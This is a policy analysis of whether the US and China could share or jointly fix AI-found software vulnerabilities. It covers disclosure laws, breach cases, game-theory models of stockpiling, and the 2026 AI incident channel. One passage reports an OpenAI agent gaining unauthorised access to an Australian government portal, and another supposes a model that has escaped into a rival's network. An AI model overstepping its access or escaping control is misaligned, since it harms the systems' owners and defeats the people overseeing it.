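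Reports began to arrive before the safeguards were finished. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says administrators were still building a way to send out details of flaws without risking leaks. Two weeks later there were no published rules on confidentiality or data sharing, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A 2015 law can give companies that share information some protection from lawsuits, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised participants to consider contracts as a fallback. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, warned in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet.

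A single store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, asked why a hacker would attack a thousand projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, recommends strict access controls and constant monitoring. The government has not said which of these measures it follows.

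Three years earlier, Cary and Del Rosso had advised the United States against copying China's database, partly because foreign spies would want to break into it. They also thought officials could do little with early reports, since makers took only about nine days to patch a flaw in 2018 and 2019. This second argument is weaker now because maintainers of open-source projects have thousands of AI-found flaws waiting, and someone who can sort them or tell power companies what to protect first has much more than nine days to help.

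Gold Eagle may hold fewer undisclosed vulnerabilities than its critics fear, because most people will still report to software makers first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody would see it as the first place to go. IBM, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each started their own coordination projects. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), published after the PHP leak, reports that OpenAI has a five-stage plan under which the maintainers decide who is told first.

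AI has made it possible for a smaller leak to break an embargo. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that AI agents could locate a flaw when told only roughly what it was about. An official who tells a colleague that there is "something in certificate handling" may have revealed enough for someone with an AI agent to find the flaw.

Chinese officials could worry that flaws submitted to Gold Eagle will be used for spying, as American officials worry about MIIT's platform. Trump's order told the Treasury to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse. The order does not ban using submitted flaws for spying or mention the equities process. There is no evidence that the NSA has taken flaws from Gold Eagle. The system is also voluntary, so a company that distrusts it can report directly to the software's maker, whereas companies in China are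 legally required to report to the ministry.

### Telling a Chinese engineer

Since March 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences for sending certain hacking tools, and the technical knowledge behind them, to countries that include China. The knowledge can be shared without a licence for "vulnerability disclosure", which means telling whoever is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix. An American researcher can therefore explain the certificate flaw to a Chinese maintainer. CNCERT/CC could arguably qualify as a recipient too, because it coordinates repairs in China.

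The rules are stricter for software built to deliver exploits, and an American company would generally need a licence to send it to a Chinese government agency. Microsoft objected that engineers often can't tell whether a foreign researcher works on behalf of a government, but the department kept the restriction in its final rule. Nobody needs a licence to share information that is already public, so an ordinary advisory can go to anyone.

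The department also made an exception for Huawei, a company under sanctions. After putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, the department let Americans continue to tell the company about flaws in its own products, and in 2020 it made a narrow version of that permission permanent. Huawei did not keep its membership of FIRST, but the exception shows that the US government can exempt the fixing of flaws from a trade restriction.

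Sanctions may reduce reports to American makers too. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that Chinese firms reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States put them on the Entity List. The drop came before China's own rules took effect, so those rules did not cause all of the decline in reports from Chinese researchers.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

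The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a shorter deadline than China's rules but covers far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells connected products or software in the EU has had to report any flaw in them that it knows attackers are exploiting. It must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, but it can hold them back for security reasons.

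In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft because they feared that intelligence agencies would use the reports or that hackers would steal them. Limiting the reports to exploited flaws reduces this danger but does not remove it. At least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw, but another could still learn of it from the reports.

The act also applies to foreign companies. If a Chinese router maker that sells in Germany discovers that hackers are exploiting its firmware, it has to tell European authorities within 24 hours and MIIT within two days. Both governments then know about an unpatched flaw without having spoken to each other. An American company selling the same kind of router in both markets would face the same two deadlines, and it could lawfully choose not to tell CISA.

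### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017, Intel told Lenovo and Alibaba about Meltdown and Spectre before it told the US government. Intel at first said it had lacked time to inform officials, but in February 2018 it told Congress that it had not informed them because there was no sign of attacks. Some suspect that the information reached the Chinese government, but nobody has shown that it did.

If the same case happened today, the 2021 rules would probably require Lenovo to report the flaw to MIIT within two days, whatever it had promised Intel, because a flaw in Intel's processors is also a flaw in the laptops that Lenovo builds around them. A maker that wants a Chinese partner's help in testing a patch now has to assume that the Chinese state will learn about the flaw.

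### Log4Shell

In 2021 Alibaba faced consequences for not telling the ministry in time about Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free library that records what a program does, and volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. On 24 November Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division, reported that an attacker could type a certain line of text into a chat window or login box and make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.

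The embargo lasted about two weeks. The volunteers' work on a fix was visible in the project's public code from the end of November, and the network company Cloudflare later found that someone had attempted an attack on 1 December. On 8 December Chen warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on Chinese social media and asked the volunteers to hurry. By 10 December a patch was available, and attackers everywhere were trying the exploit. CyberScoop describes the clean-up as a "massive, multi-month coordination effort", partly because few companies knew which of their products contained Log4j.

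Later that month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information because it had not told the ministry about the flaw promptly. Alibaba was allowed to tell Apache, and said it had followed normal industry practice and had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. But a Chinese engineer could easily conclude that it is safest to tell the ministry first.

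The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, put questions to the Chinese government about Log4Shell. Its July 2022 report found no evidence that China had used early knowledge of the flaw to attack anyone. The case is a poor test of the two-day rule, though, because MIIT said it heard about the flaw only on 9 December, from another organisation, when it was already public. The board worried that China's rules could let the state use early knowledge of flaws for attacks in future, and that the penalty could discourage researchers from reporting to makers.

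### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has given security companies in its Active Protections Program technical details before it releases a patch, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. In 2025 the members included at least a dozen Chinese companies, which had been subject to the two-day rule since 2021.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents inside organisations, at a hacking contest in Berlin. The Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, gave Microsoft the details privately. According to Dustin Childs of the Initiative, Microsoft notified members of its programme in stages on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first attacks that Microsoft saw also came on 7 July, one day before the patch. The patch was incomplete, and hackers later broke into more than 400 organisations, including the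 agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China for many of the attacks. China denied involvement.

The timing made people suspect a leak from the programme, and Microsoft investigated. Childs thought information had leaked somewhere. That is plausible, because the first attacks came before there was a patch that attackers could have used to work out the flaw. But the contest organisers and Microsoft's own staff also knew the details, and somebody could have found the same flaw independently. Most of the later attacks could have happened without a leak, since by then anyone could study the faulty patch. Microsoft has not published evidence that a member was responsible.

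Chinese hackers' attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in early 2021 had raised a similar suspicion, also without a public finding. The evidence is much firmer in a case from 2012, when Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, after attack code from the programme appeared on a public website. Microsoft said the company had broken its confidentiality agreement, but did not say that the code had gone to the Chinese government. This is the only one of these cases in which the software maker publicly named the source of a leak.

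In August 2025 Microsoft changed the terms without waiting for proof. Partner companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, no longer receive sample attack code. Instead of early notice, they get a general written description when the patch comes out. They therefore start protecting their customers against new attacks later, and some of those customers are ordinary Chinese businesses that run Microsoft's software.

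### What each law leaves open

Parallel fixing is legal everywhere, because anyone may install a public patch. The other three levels of cooperation depend on whose rules apply.

| Rules | Simultaneous notice | Early notice to a rival state | Pooled search with a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules | Permitted, though the police ministry can delay publication during major national events | Barred for companies and researchers | Barred where it means sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the maker |
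| US equities process | Permitted | Not barred, but the charter provides only for telling allies | Not barred, but agencies could still keep flaws back |
| Gold Eagle | Permitted | No published procedure | No published procedure |
| US export rules | Permitted | Permitted if the recipient fixes the flaw or coordinates the fix | Hindered, because sharing some tools with a Chinese agency needs a licence |
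| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Permitted | No channel to governments outside the EU | Not covered |

China's ban on telling foreigners about unpatched flaws appears to apply to CNCERT/CC, because it officially counts as a non-governmental organisation. Beijing could make an exception, and would have to do so before CNCERT/CC could safely send an American team an unpatched flaw. Washington would mainly have to decide what the NSA may do with a flaw that China reports. The equities charter lets the review board secretly tell allied governments about a flaw while keeping it from the maker. A Chinese team that warned the United States about the certificate flaw would want a promise that the board could not do this with its report.

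Both countries' rules allow a researcher to report a flaw to the software's maker. The engineer in Hangzhou and an engineer in Ohio can each send the certificate flaw to the library's maintainers the day they find it, without a licence or a treaty. The maintainers can then give both national CERTs the patch at the same time. If they want to warn the CERTs earlier, they have to consider that China's shares its reports with the MSS and that the American one works closely with the NSA.

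## When does a state gain more by fixing a flaw than by keeping it?

Suppose an intelligence agency finds the certificate flaw in the encryption library. It can report the flaw to the maintainers, which protects power companies both at home and in the rival country, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on the rival. Keeping it secret is risky because the rival may find the same flaw and use it first.

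### The basic sum

Let V be the value of the flaw to the agency's country over a year, L the damage if the rival finds and uses it, and p the chance that this happens within the year. On average, keeping the flaw costs p × L, so the state gains by keeping it when

V > p × L

and by fixing it when p × L is larger. If V is 10 and L is 100, in millions of dollars or any other unit, the two sides balance at p = 0.10. With a 6% chance of discovery, keeping the flaw brings in 10 and costs 6. With a 15% chance it still brings in 10 but costs 15, and the state should report it.

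The state can repeat this calculation as the numbers change, and the US equities process requires a review every year. When attackers already have the flaw, as with PHP in October 2026, p is close to 1. p is also higher if a rival could steal the flaw instead of finding it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on a vulnerability that the NSA had kept secret and then lost control of.

### Two estimates from 2017

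Most of the argument has been about the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else independently finds a vulnerability that one party already knows about. Two studies from 2017, well before AI could search code, estimated this rate, one at below 10% and the other at above 10%.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection resembled what a capable state might own. In the median one-year window, other people found and published 5.76% of the group's flaws that were still unpublished at the start. In the median 90-day window, the share was 0.87%.

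At that rate the state in the example should keep its flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly concluded that officials acting in good faith in the US equities process would rarely vote to disclose if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough.

But RAND's survival figures imply a higher rate. A quarter of the exploits had become public within 1.51 years, or about 17% a year for young flaws. The average life of 6.9 years, which Ablon and Bogart calculated by assuming a constant risk, implies about 13%. At either rate, the state in the example would gain more by fixing the flaw. These rates are probably higher because the survival analysis left out flaws whose fate was unknown and flaws that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code. Rediscovery also varied a great deal from year to year, and a median gives little weight to the years when it was high.

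*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug reports to count how many serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android and OpenSSL had a second, independent reporter. The first version, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year, according to Naked Security. A rate that high would favor fixing a flaw over keeping it.

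The July figure was too high because some of Chrome's "duplicate" reports came from Google's automatic testing system and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After checking the records by hand, Herr and colleagues published a revision in October covering 2,679 flaws, with an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. They also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

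| Source of the flaws | Rediscovery rate | Expected cost of keeping (L = 100) | Better choice if V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private group | 5.76% | 5.8 | Keep |
| OpenSSL | 3.5% | 3.5 | Keep |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 10.8 | Fix, narrowly |
| Firefox | 14.0% | 14.0 | Fix |
| Android | 21.9% | 21.9 | Fix |

OpenSSL is the closest match to the encryption library in the example, but its figure is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws. The project's records don't count Heartbleed, which Google and a Finnish company found within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years.

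The studies differ mainly because they counted different things. RAND's group looked for flaws that it could turn into reliable weapons, often by reading code closely, and most were in closed products such as Microsoft's. The browser and Android flaws came from code that many bounty hunters were searching, often with similar automatic tools. Easy flaws also get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

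The time limits also differed. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the patch came out, since nobody reports a flaw that is already public. More than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android arrived within a month. A state that keeps a flaw leaves it unpatched for much longer, so their method probably understates how often someone else would eventually find it.

For an agency with a stock of carefully chosen exploits, RAND's sample is the better guide, though it comes from one group. Neither study measures p directly. Both miss rival agencies that find a flaw and keep it secret, which biases their rates downward. Both also count discoveries by people who don't plan to attack anyone, including most people who report browser bugs, which biases the rates upward.

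### Do AI systems find the same flaws?

If both countries run similar models over the same code, they should find more of the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart had already noted that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same vulnerabilities, even deeply buried ones. In the spring of 2026, four parties separately reported the same OpenSSL flaw, which is consistent with this. If AI doubled RAND's rate to about 12%, the state in the example should fix the flaw instead of keeping it.

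Some experiments suggest that different AI models find many of the same flaws. In *QuiLL* (2025), different language models recognised largely the same known vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that had introduced a flaw. The four best, including the Chinese model GLM 5.3, each found about 75% of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, three such agents together would have found about 98%. The top three together found only about 90%, because they tended to miss the same flaws.

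Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, compared AI agents with human maintainers on 20 open-source projects. The agents all reported similar types of bug, while the maintainers had fixed a rather different mix. Repeated runs of one OpenAI model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Most of the bugs were not security flaws, and two runs of one model should agree more than an American and a Chinese model would. Still, if models resemble each other more than they resemble people, older rates based on human researchers will understate the overlap between two states that both use AI.

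The best evidence against a high overlap comes from a harder task. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested seven models on parts of the Windows core, without the source code or any hint of where a flaw might be. Across all the experiments, the models found 146 previously unknown flaws that still crashed a Windows version released nine months later. The comparison between models included 110 discoveries of such flaws. In 77 of these, another model had examined the same function, a small block of code, and never reported a flaw in it.

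These results are compatible because a model can be good at recognising a flaw and still be unlikely to come across it. In the code-review test, the agents looked at a change that contained a flaw, but in Windows they had to choose among thousands of functions and then build a working crash. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) cites a similar contrast. When a researcher named Fort showed small open models the vulnerable function by itself, they often recognised flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

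So AI has probably raised p most for fairly obvious flaws in widely searched open-source code. For a subtle flaw deep in a closed product, p may still be low. None of these experiments gives a yearly rate, because nobody knows how often a rival agency searches a particular program or how much computing power it uses to do so.

### When a higher p doesn't favour disclosure

The argument from a rising p depends on the two sides being about equally good at searching. A side with much better models can expect to know most of the flaws the other finds, while keeping many that the other misses. In the code-review test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed, and missed only four that the predecessor had found. In the Windows test, the three open-weight models each found 13 to 19 flaws, while the leading closed models each found 25 to 116.

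A weaker state can't always make up for this by searching longer. In the last third of its run, GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in Windows, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two. With V and L as before, p might be 0.04 for the stronger state, which would then keep the flaw. For the weaker state, p might be 0.50, so keeping the same flaw would mean an expected loss of 50 for a gain of 10.

Such a lead may be short, however, since the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind in British tests. Suppose p is 0.02 for the first six months, until the rival's next model arrives, and 0.20 for the following six. Half a year of access is worth 5. The leader gains by keeping the flaw for the first six months, when the expected loss is 2, but should report it before the next six, when the expected loss is 20, so an annual review would come too late.

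A state may gain more by keeping a flaw that is mainly in its rival's systems, even if the flaw is certain to be discovered. For example, if thousands of Chinese companies use an accounting program and almost no American ones do, L might be 5 for the United States. Keeping the flaw would then be the better choice even with p at 1, because the gain of 10 is still twice the loss. China would have faced a similar calculation with the old American routers that Volt Typhoon used. The calculation favours fixing only for software on which both countries depend. If a proposal for joint remediation covered everything, each side would have to give up the flaws it could exploit at least risk to itself.

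The number of flaws still to be found also matters, because a state with a hundred ways into the same system loses little by reporting one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled AI systems that search more creatively than people do, and concluded that they would keep finding flaws for a long time. GPT-6 Sol's late run of discoveries in Windows is consistent with that. If this abundance lowers V from 10 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the state should disclose even at RAND's rate.

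That would produce many more disclosures without a rise in p. The rival would not be much safer, because the state could report 90 flaws and attack with the other ten. L would also fall, because a rival with many other ways in would do nearly as much damage after one was closed. If L falls from 100 to 10 while V falls from 10 to 1, the threshold is back at 0.10. A large stock therefore reduces what a state loses by disclosing each flaw, but does much less to make it give up its ability to attack.

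### The rival has the same choice

Besides searching for flaws and attacking, the rival has to decide whether to report what it finds, and each state's best choice depends on the other's. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models these choices as a game.

Two states run the same software, and one discovers a flaw. That state either reports the flaw to the maker, who fixes it at once, or stockpiles it. If it stockpiles the flaw, the other state may find it too and face the same choice, without knowing whether it was first. A state that alone holds a flaw gains 1, and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, their threats to each other cancel out. But each country also loses an amount δ (delta), between 0 and 1, if the flaw goes unfixed, because criminals can use it. If either state reports the flaw, both get 0.

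Suppose the two states are equally skilled, so each is equally likely to find the flaw first, and the other then has a 50% chance of finding it too. Let δ be 0.2. If the United States stockpiles while China discloses, then in a quarter of cases only the United States knows of the flaw, so it gains 0.8 and China loses 1.2. In the other cases China finds and reports the flaw, and neither side gains or loses. The averages are 0.20 for the United States and −0.30 for China. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table, which list the American result first.

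| | China discloses | China stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States discloses** | 0, 0 | −0.30, 0.20 |
| **United States stockpiles** | 0.20, −0.30 | −0.20, −0.20 |

The United States does better by stockpiling, whatever China does. If China discloses, the United States gets 0.20 by stockpiling and 0 by disclosing. If China stockpiles, the United States gets −0.20 by stockpiling and −0.30 by disclosing. China faces the same payoffs, so both stockpile and lose 0.20, although both would do better if both disclosed.

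Greater harm from crime encourages disclosure, but it may lead only one state to disclose. With equal skill and δ above one-third, a state that expects its rival to stockpile does better to disclose. The rival then has good reason to keep stockpiling, because the other state bears the burden of the fixes. Mutual disclosure is stable only if δ reaches 1, when the harm from crime cancels the whole advantage of holding a flaw alone. In a second version of the game, in which states use the flaws to attack, mutual disclosure is never stable.

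If the states differ in skill, the weaker one discloses. With δ at 0.2, a state whose rival stockpiles does better to disclose if it finds fewer than a third of the flaws first. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may not help much in practice, because a weak searcher has few flaws to report.

They also treated the rediscovery rate as a separate number, which allows a test of the argument about AI. When the states are equally skilled, both stockpile until δ reaches about 0.89 at a rediscovery rate of 6%, but only until it reaches 0.33 at a rate of 50%. More overlap therefore makes disclosure more attractive, but beyond those points only one state switches to disclosing. A state whose rival always discloses still gains by stockpiling, as long as it has some chance of holding a flaw alone.

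The game is a simplification. Real states disagree about what a flaw is worth, and they have more than one rival. They also face the choice thousands of times, so a state could disclose flaws as long as its rival does and stop if the rival cheats. In principle this could make mutual disclosure stable, but only if each side could detect cheating.

### What neither side can check

Suppose the United States and China agree to search the encryption library and report everything they find. The United States finds 100 flaws, reports 90 and keeps the ten best. China finds 40, of which the United States reported 37. The United States may have withheld the other three, or its models may have missed them. In the Windows test, models often examined a function without finding the flaw that another model found there, so the United States could believably claim to have missed them.

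At RAND's rate, there is about a 45% chance that someone else will find at least one of the ten hidden flaws within a year. Even if one does surface, China can't tell whether the United States already knew about it, because Chinese engineers can't run the American models to check whether those models would have found it.

If the two states find mostly the same flaws, cheating would be easier to detect, because each would notice a flaw missing from the other's list. Cheating would also be less useful, because the rival would soon find the hidden flaw anyway. The flaws most worth hiding are the ones the other side is least likely to find, and therefore least able to notice missing from a list.

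An unreported flaw is easy to hide, which already weakens the case for a treaty and would also make inspections difficult. Moore and colleagues raised this problem in 2010, when Russia was proposing a ban on offensive cyber operations.

Each side can check whether the other has reported a particular flaw, because the maintainers receive the report and the patch is public. A state can therefore prove that it disclosed 90 flaws, but not that it had no others.

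### Ten days or sixty

In the game, reporting a flaw also fixes it at once, but in reality attackers can keep using it on systems without the patch. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. A country that installs patches slowly therefore risks more harm from disclosure than one that installs them quickly.

Suppose one country patches its important systems in 10 days and the other takes 60. Attackers need three days to build an exploit from the patch, as in the example of the two power companies, so the fast country is exposed for 7 days and the slow one for 57. If each day of exposure causes expected damage of 0.2, disclosure causes expected damage of 1.4 to the fast country and 11.4 to the slow one.

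If this cost is E, fixing is now better than keeping only when p × L is larger than V + E. With V at 10 and L at 100 for both countries, their thresholds for p now differ because E differs between them.

| | Patches in 10 days | Patches in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days exposed after the exploit appears | 7 | 57 |
| Expected damage while patching (E) | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Value of p above which fixing pays | 0.114 | 0.214 |

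If p is 0.15, the fast country gains by disclosing and the slow one gains by keeping quiet, even though they run the same software and face the same chance of discovery. The slow country might also want the fast one to keep quiet.

It would have good reason, because disclosure also shifts the balance between the two countries. The fast country is safe from day 10, while the slow one remains exposed until day 60. An agency in the fast country could report a flaw, wait for its own power companies to patch, and use the exploit for another 50 days against power companies in the slow country. The report would look like a contribution to common security, and it would partly be one, since the slow country would eventually be safe too.

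These numbers overstate the slow country's loss if the flaw is likely to become public later anyway, because keeping quiet then only delays the same 57 days. National averages also don't show the difference between cloud services and substations, and an attacker cares about the gap in the systems it wants to reach.

A country that patches slowly can lower its threshold without its rival's help. If it cut its patching time from 60 days to 20, E would fall from 11.4 to 3.4, and the country would gain more by fixing a flaw than by keeping it once p exceeded 0.134 instead of 0.214.

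## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Two states could change these calculations by promising to report the flaws they find, or at least to warn each other of danger. The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024. By early December 2026, they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. No known public text from the talks commits either side to share or fix vulnerabilities.

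### One meeting in Geneva

In November 2023 the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as a "setting up the table" meeting, after which each side published its own account but neither announced any concrete cooperation. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest.

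American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted AI rules to be written mainly at the UN. China Daily, a state newspaper, carried a warning that some countries could use AI to "suppress, frustrate and encircle other nations".

China's account of an August 2024 meeting between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser pointed to a second round of AI talks, but it did not take place before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But as Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, noted in September 2026, more than two years passed after the Geneva talks without an official AI dialogue. The change of president and the trade war of 2025 probably explain much of the gap.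 The Geneva talks had also left officials no unfinished work to return to.

### Beijing in May

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In a memo shortly before the trip, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American companies' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

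China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This confirmed earlier remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had spoken of a "protocol" on non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorists. The two-sentence Chinese statement did not mention non-state actors.

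Non-state actors are an easy first subject for agreement, because a gang that attacks a hospital in Ohio might attack one in Jiangsu next, and neither government has to admit anything about its own hacking. But a protocol on criminals would not restrain government hackers, and each side hesitates to reveal a flaw mainly because the other's government hackers might exploit it.

Observers disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said it had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less confident about what the new channels would deliver.

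### New York and Washington in September

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported for the Associated Press that China's state news agency said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". A consultant quoted in the same story called the mechanism an "initial outcome", but it was still an American proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

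Trump and Xi met for about 90 minutes at the White House on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and Trump called for stronger cooperation. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He considered the US Department of Justice the only guardrail it needed.

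The White House published the outcome late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
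| Next exchange of views | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | The two countries agreed "to establish" one for SI incidents | The two countries agreed "to establish" one for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft. In both, the channel has yet to be set up. But Washington said the dialogue already existed, while Beijing said it had only agreed to create one.

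The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but China's text, a day later, did not use it. The word itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when American officials are the only source for a claim that Xi agreed to something.

The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Afterwards, on 28 September, China called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

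### Who would answer, and about what?

Neither September text names an office to run the channel, defines an incident or specifies what the recipient of an alert must do. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) called it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert and what each side would tell the other. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the channel as a future proposal. The two governments were still developing it on 12 November, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026), which says it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models.

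Some cases would easily fit that description. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If the portal had been in Shanghai, the United States would have had an obvious reason to use the channel.

A ransomware gang that attacked a hospital in Ohio with a Chinese open-weight model would be a harder case. The gang would be running the model itself, so Beijing might not know about the attack. Even if it knew, it might not accept that the incident "involved" a Chinese model in a way that made China responsible for the warning.

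The certificate flaw in the shared encryption library would probably not count, because even if a model had found it, no model would have misbehaved and no attack would have happened yet.

It is also unclear who would receive warnings sent through the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, are both economic officials. Bessent's Treasury also leads Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities, so the department that negotiated the channel already helps collect the flaws a joint scheme would need. Neither September text links Gold Eagle to the channel. A link would help officials judge which warnings were urgent, but American companies might stop reporting to Gold Eagle if they thought Beijing could learn about their unpatched flaws.

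A foreign ministry official led China's delegation to Geneva in 2024, but the industry ministry receives the vulnerability reports and the Cyberspace Administration controls the national CERT. Even if a diplomat could receive an alert at any hour, finding the right engineer could still take most of a day.

Calls on the channel might also go unanswered. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The link that Washington and Moscow set up for cyber incidents in 2013 at least used centres staffed around the clock. American experience with Beijing is less encouraging. According to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A China-US Focus commentary on the 2024 talks described an AI incidents hotline as "of questionable value" because of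 such problems with earlier crisis channels. The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft also included a hotline.

That record mostly concerns crises in which one side blamed the other. An alert such as "one of our models has escaped and may be in your network" is easier to answer than an accusation, because the sender is asking the recipient to protect itself. But it is much harder to send, because the sender has to admit the failure.

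### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a New York speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. Bessent also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

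Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether this conversation was the exchange that both governments had promised for November.

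The next day Bessent was more definite. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Xi sees the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

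Even a detailed agreement on human control would do little about software vulnerabilities. An intelligence agency could have an AI model search the encryption library, keep the certificate flaw secret and let a human officer decide when to use it. The power companies would be no safer, although a human would be in full control.

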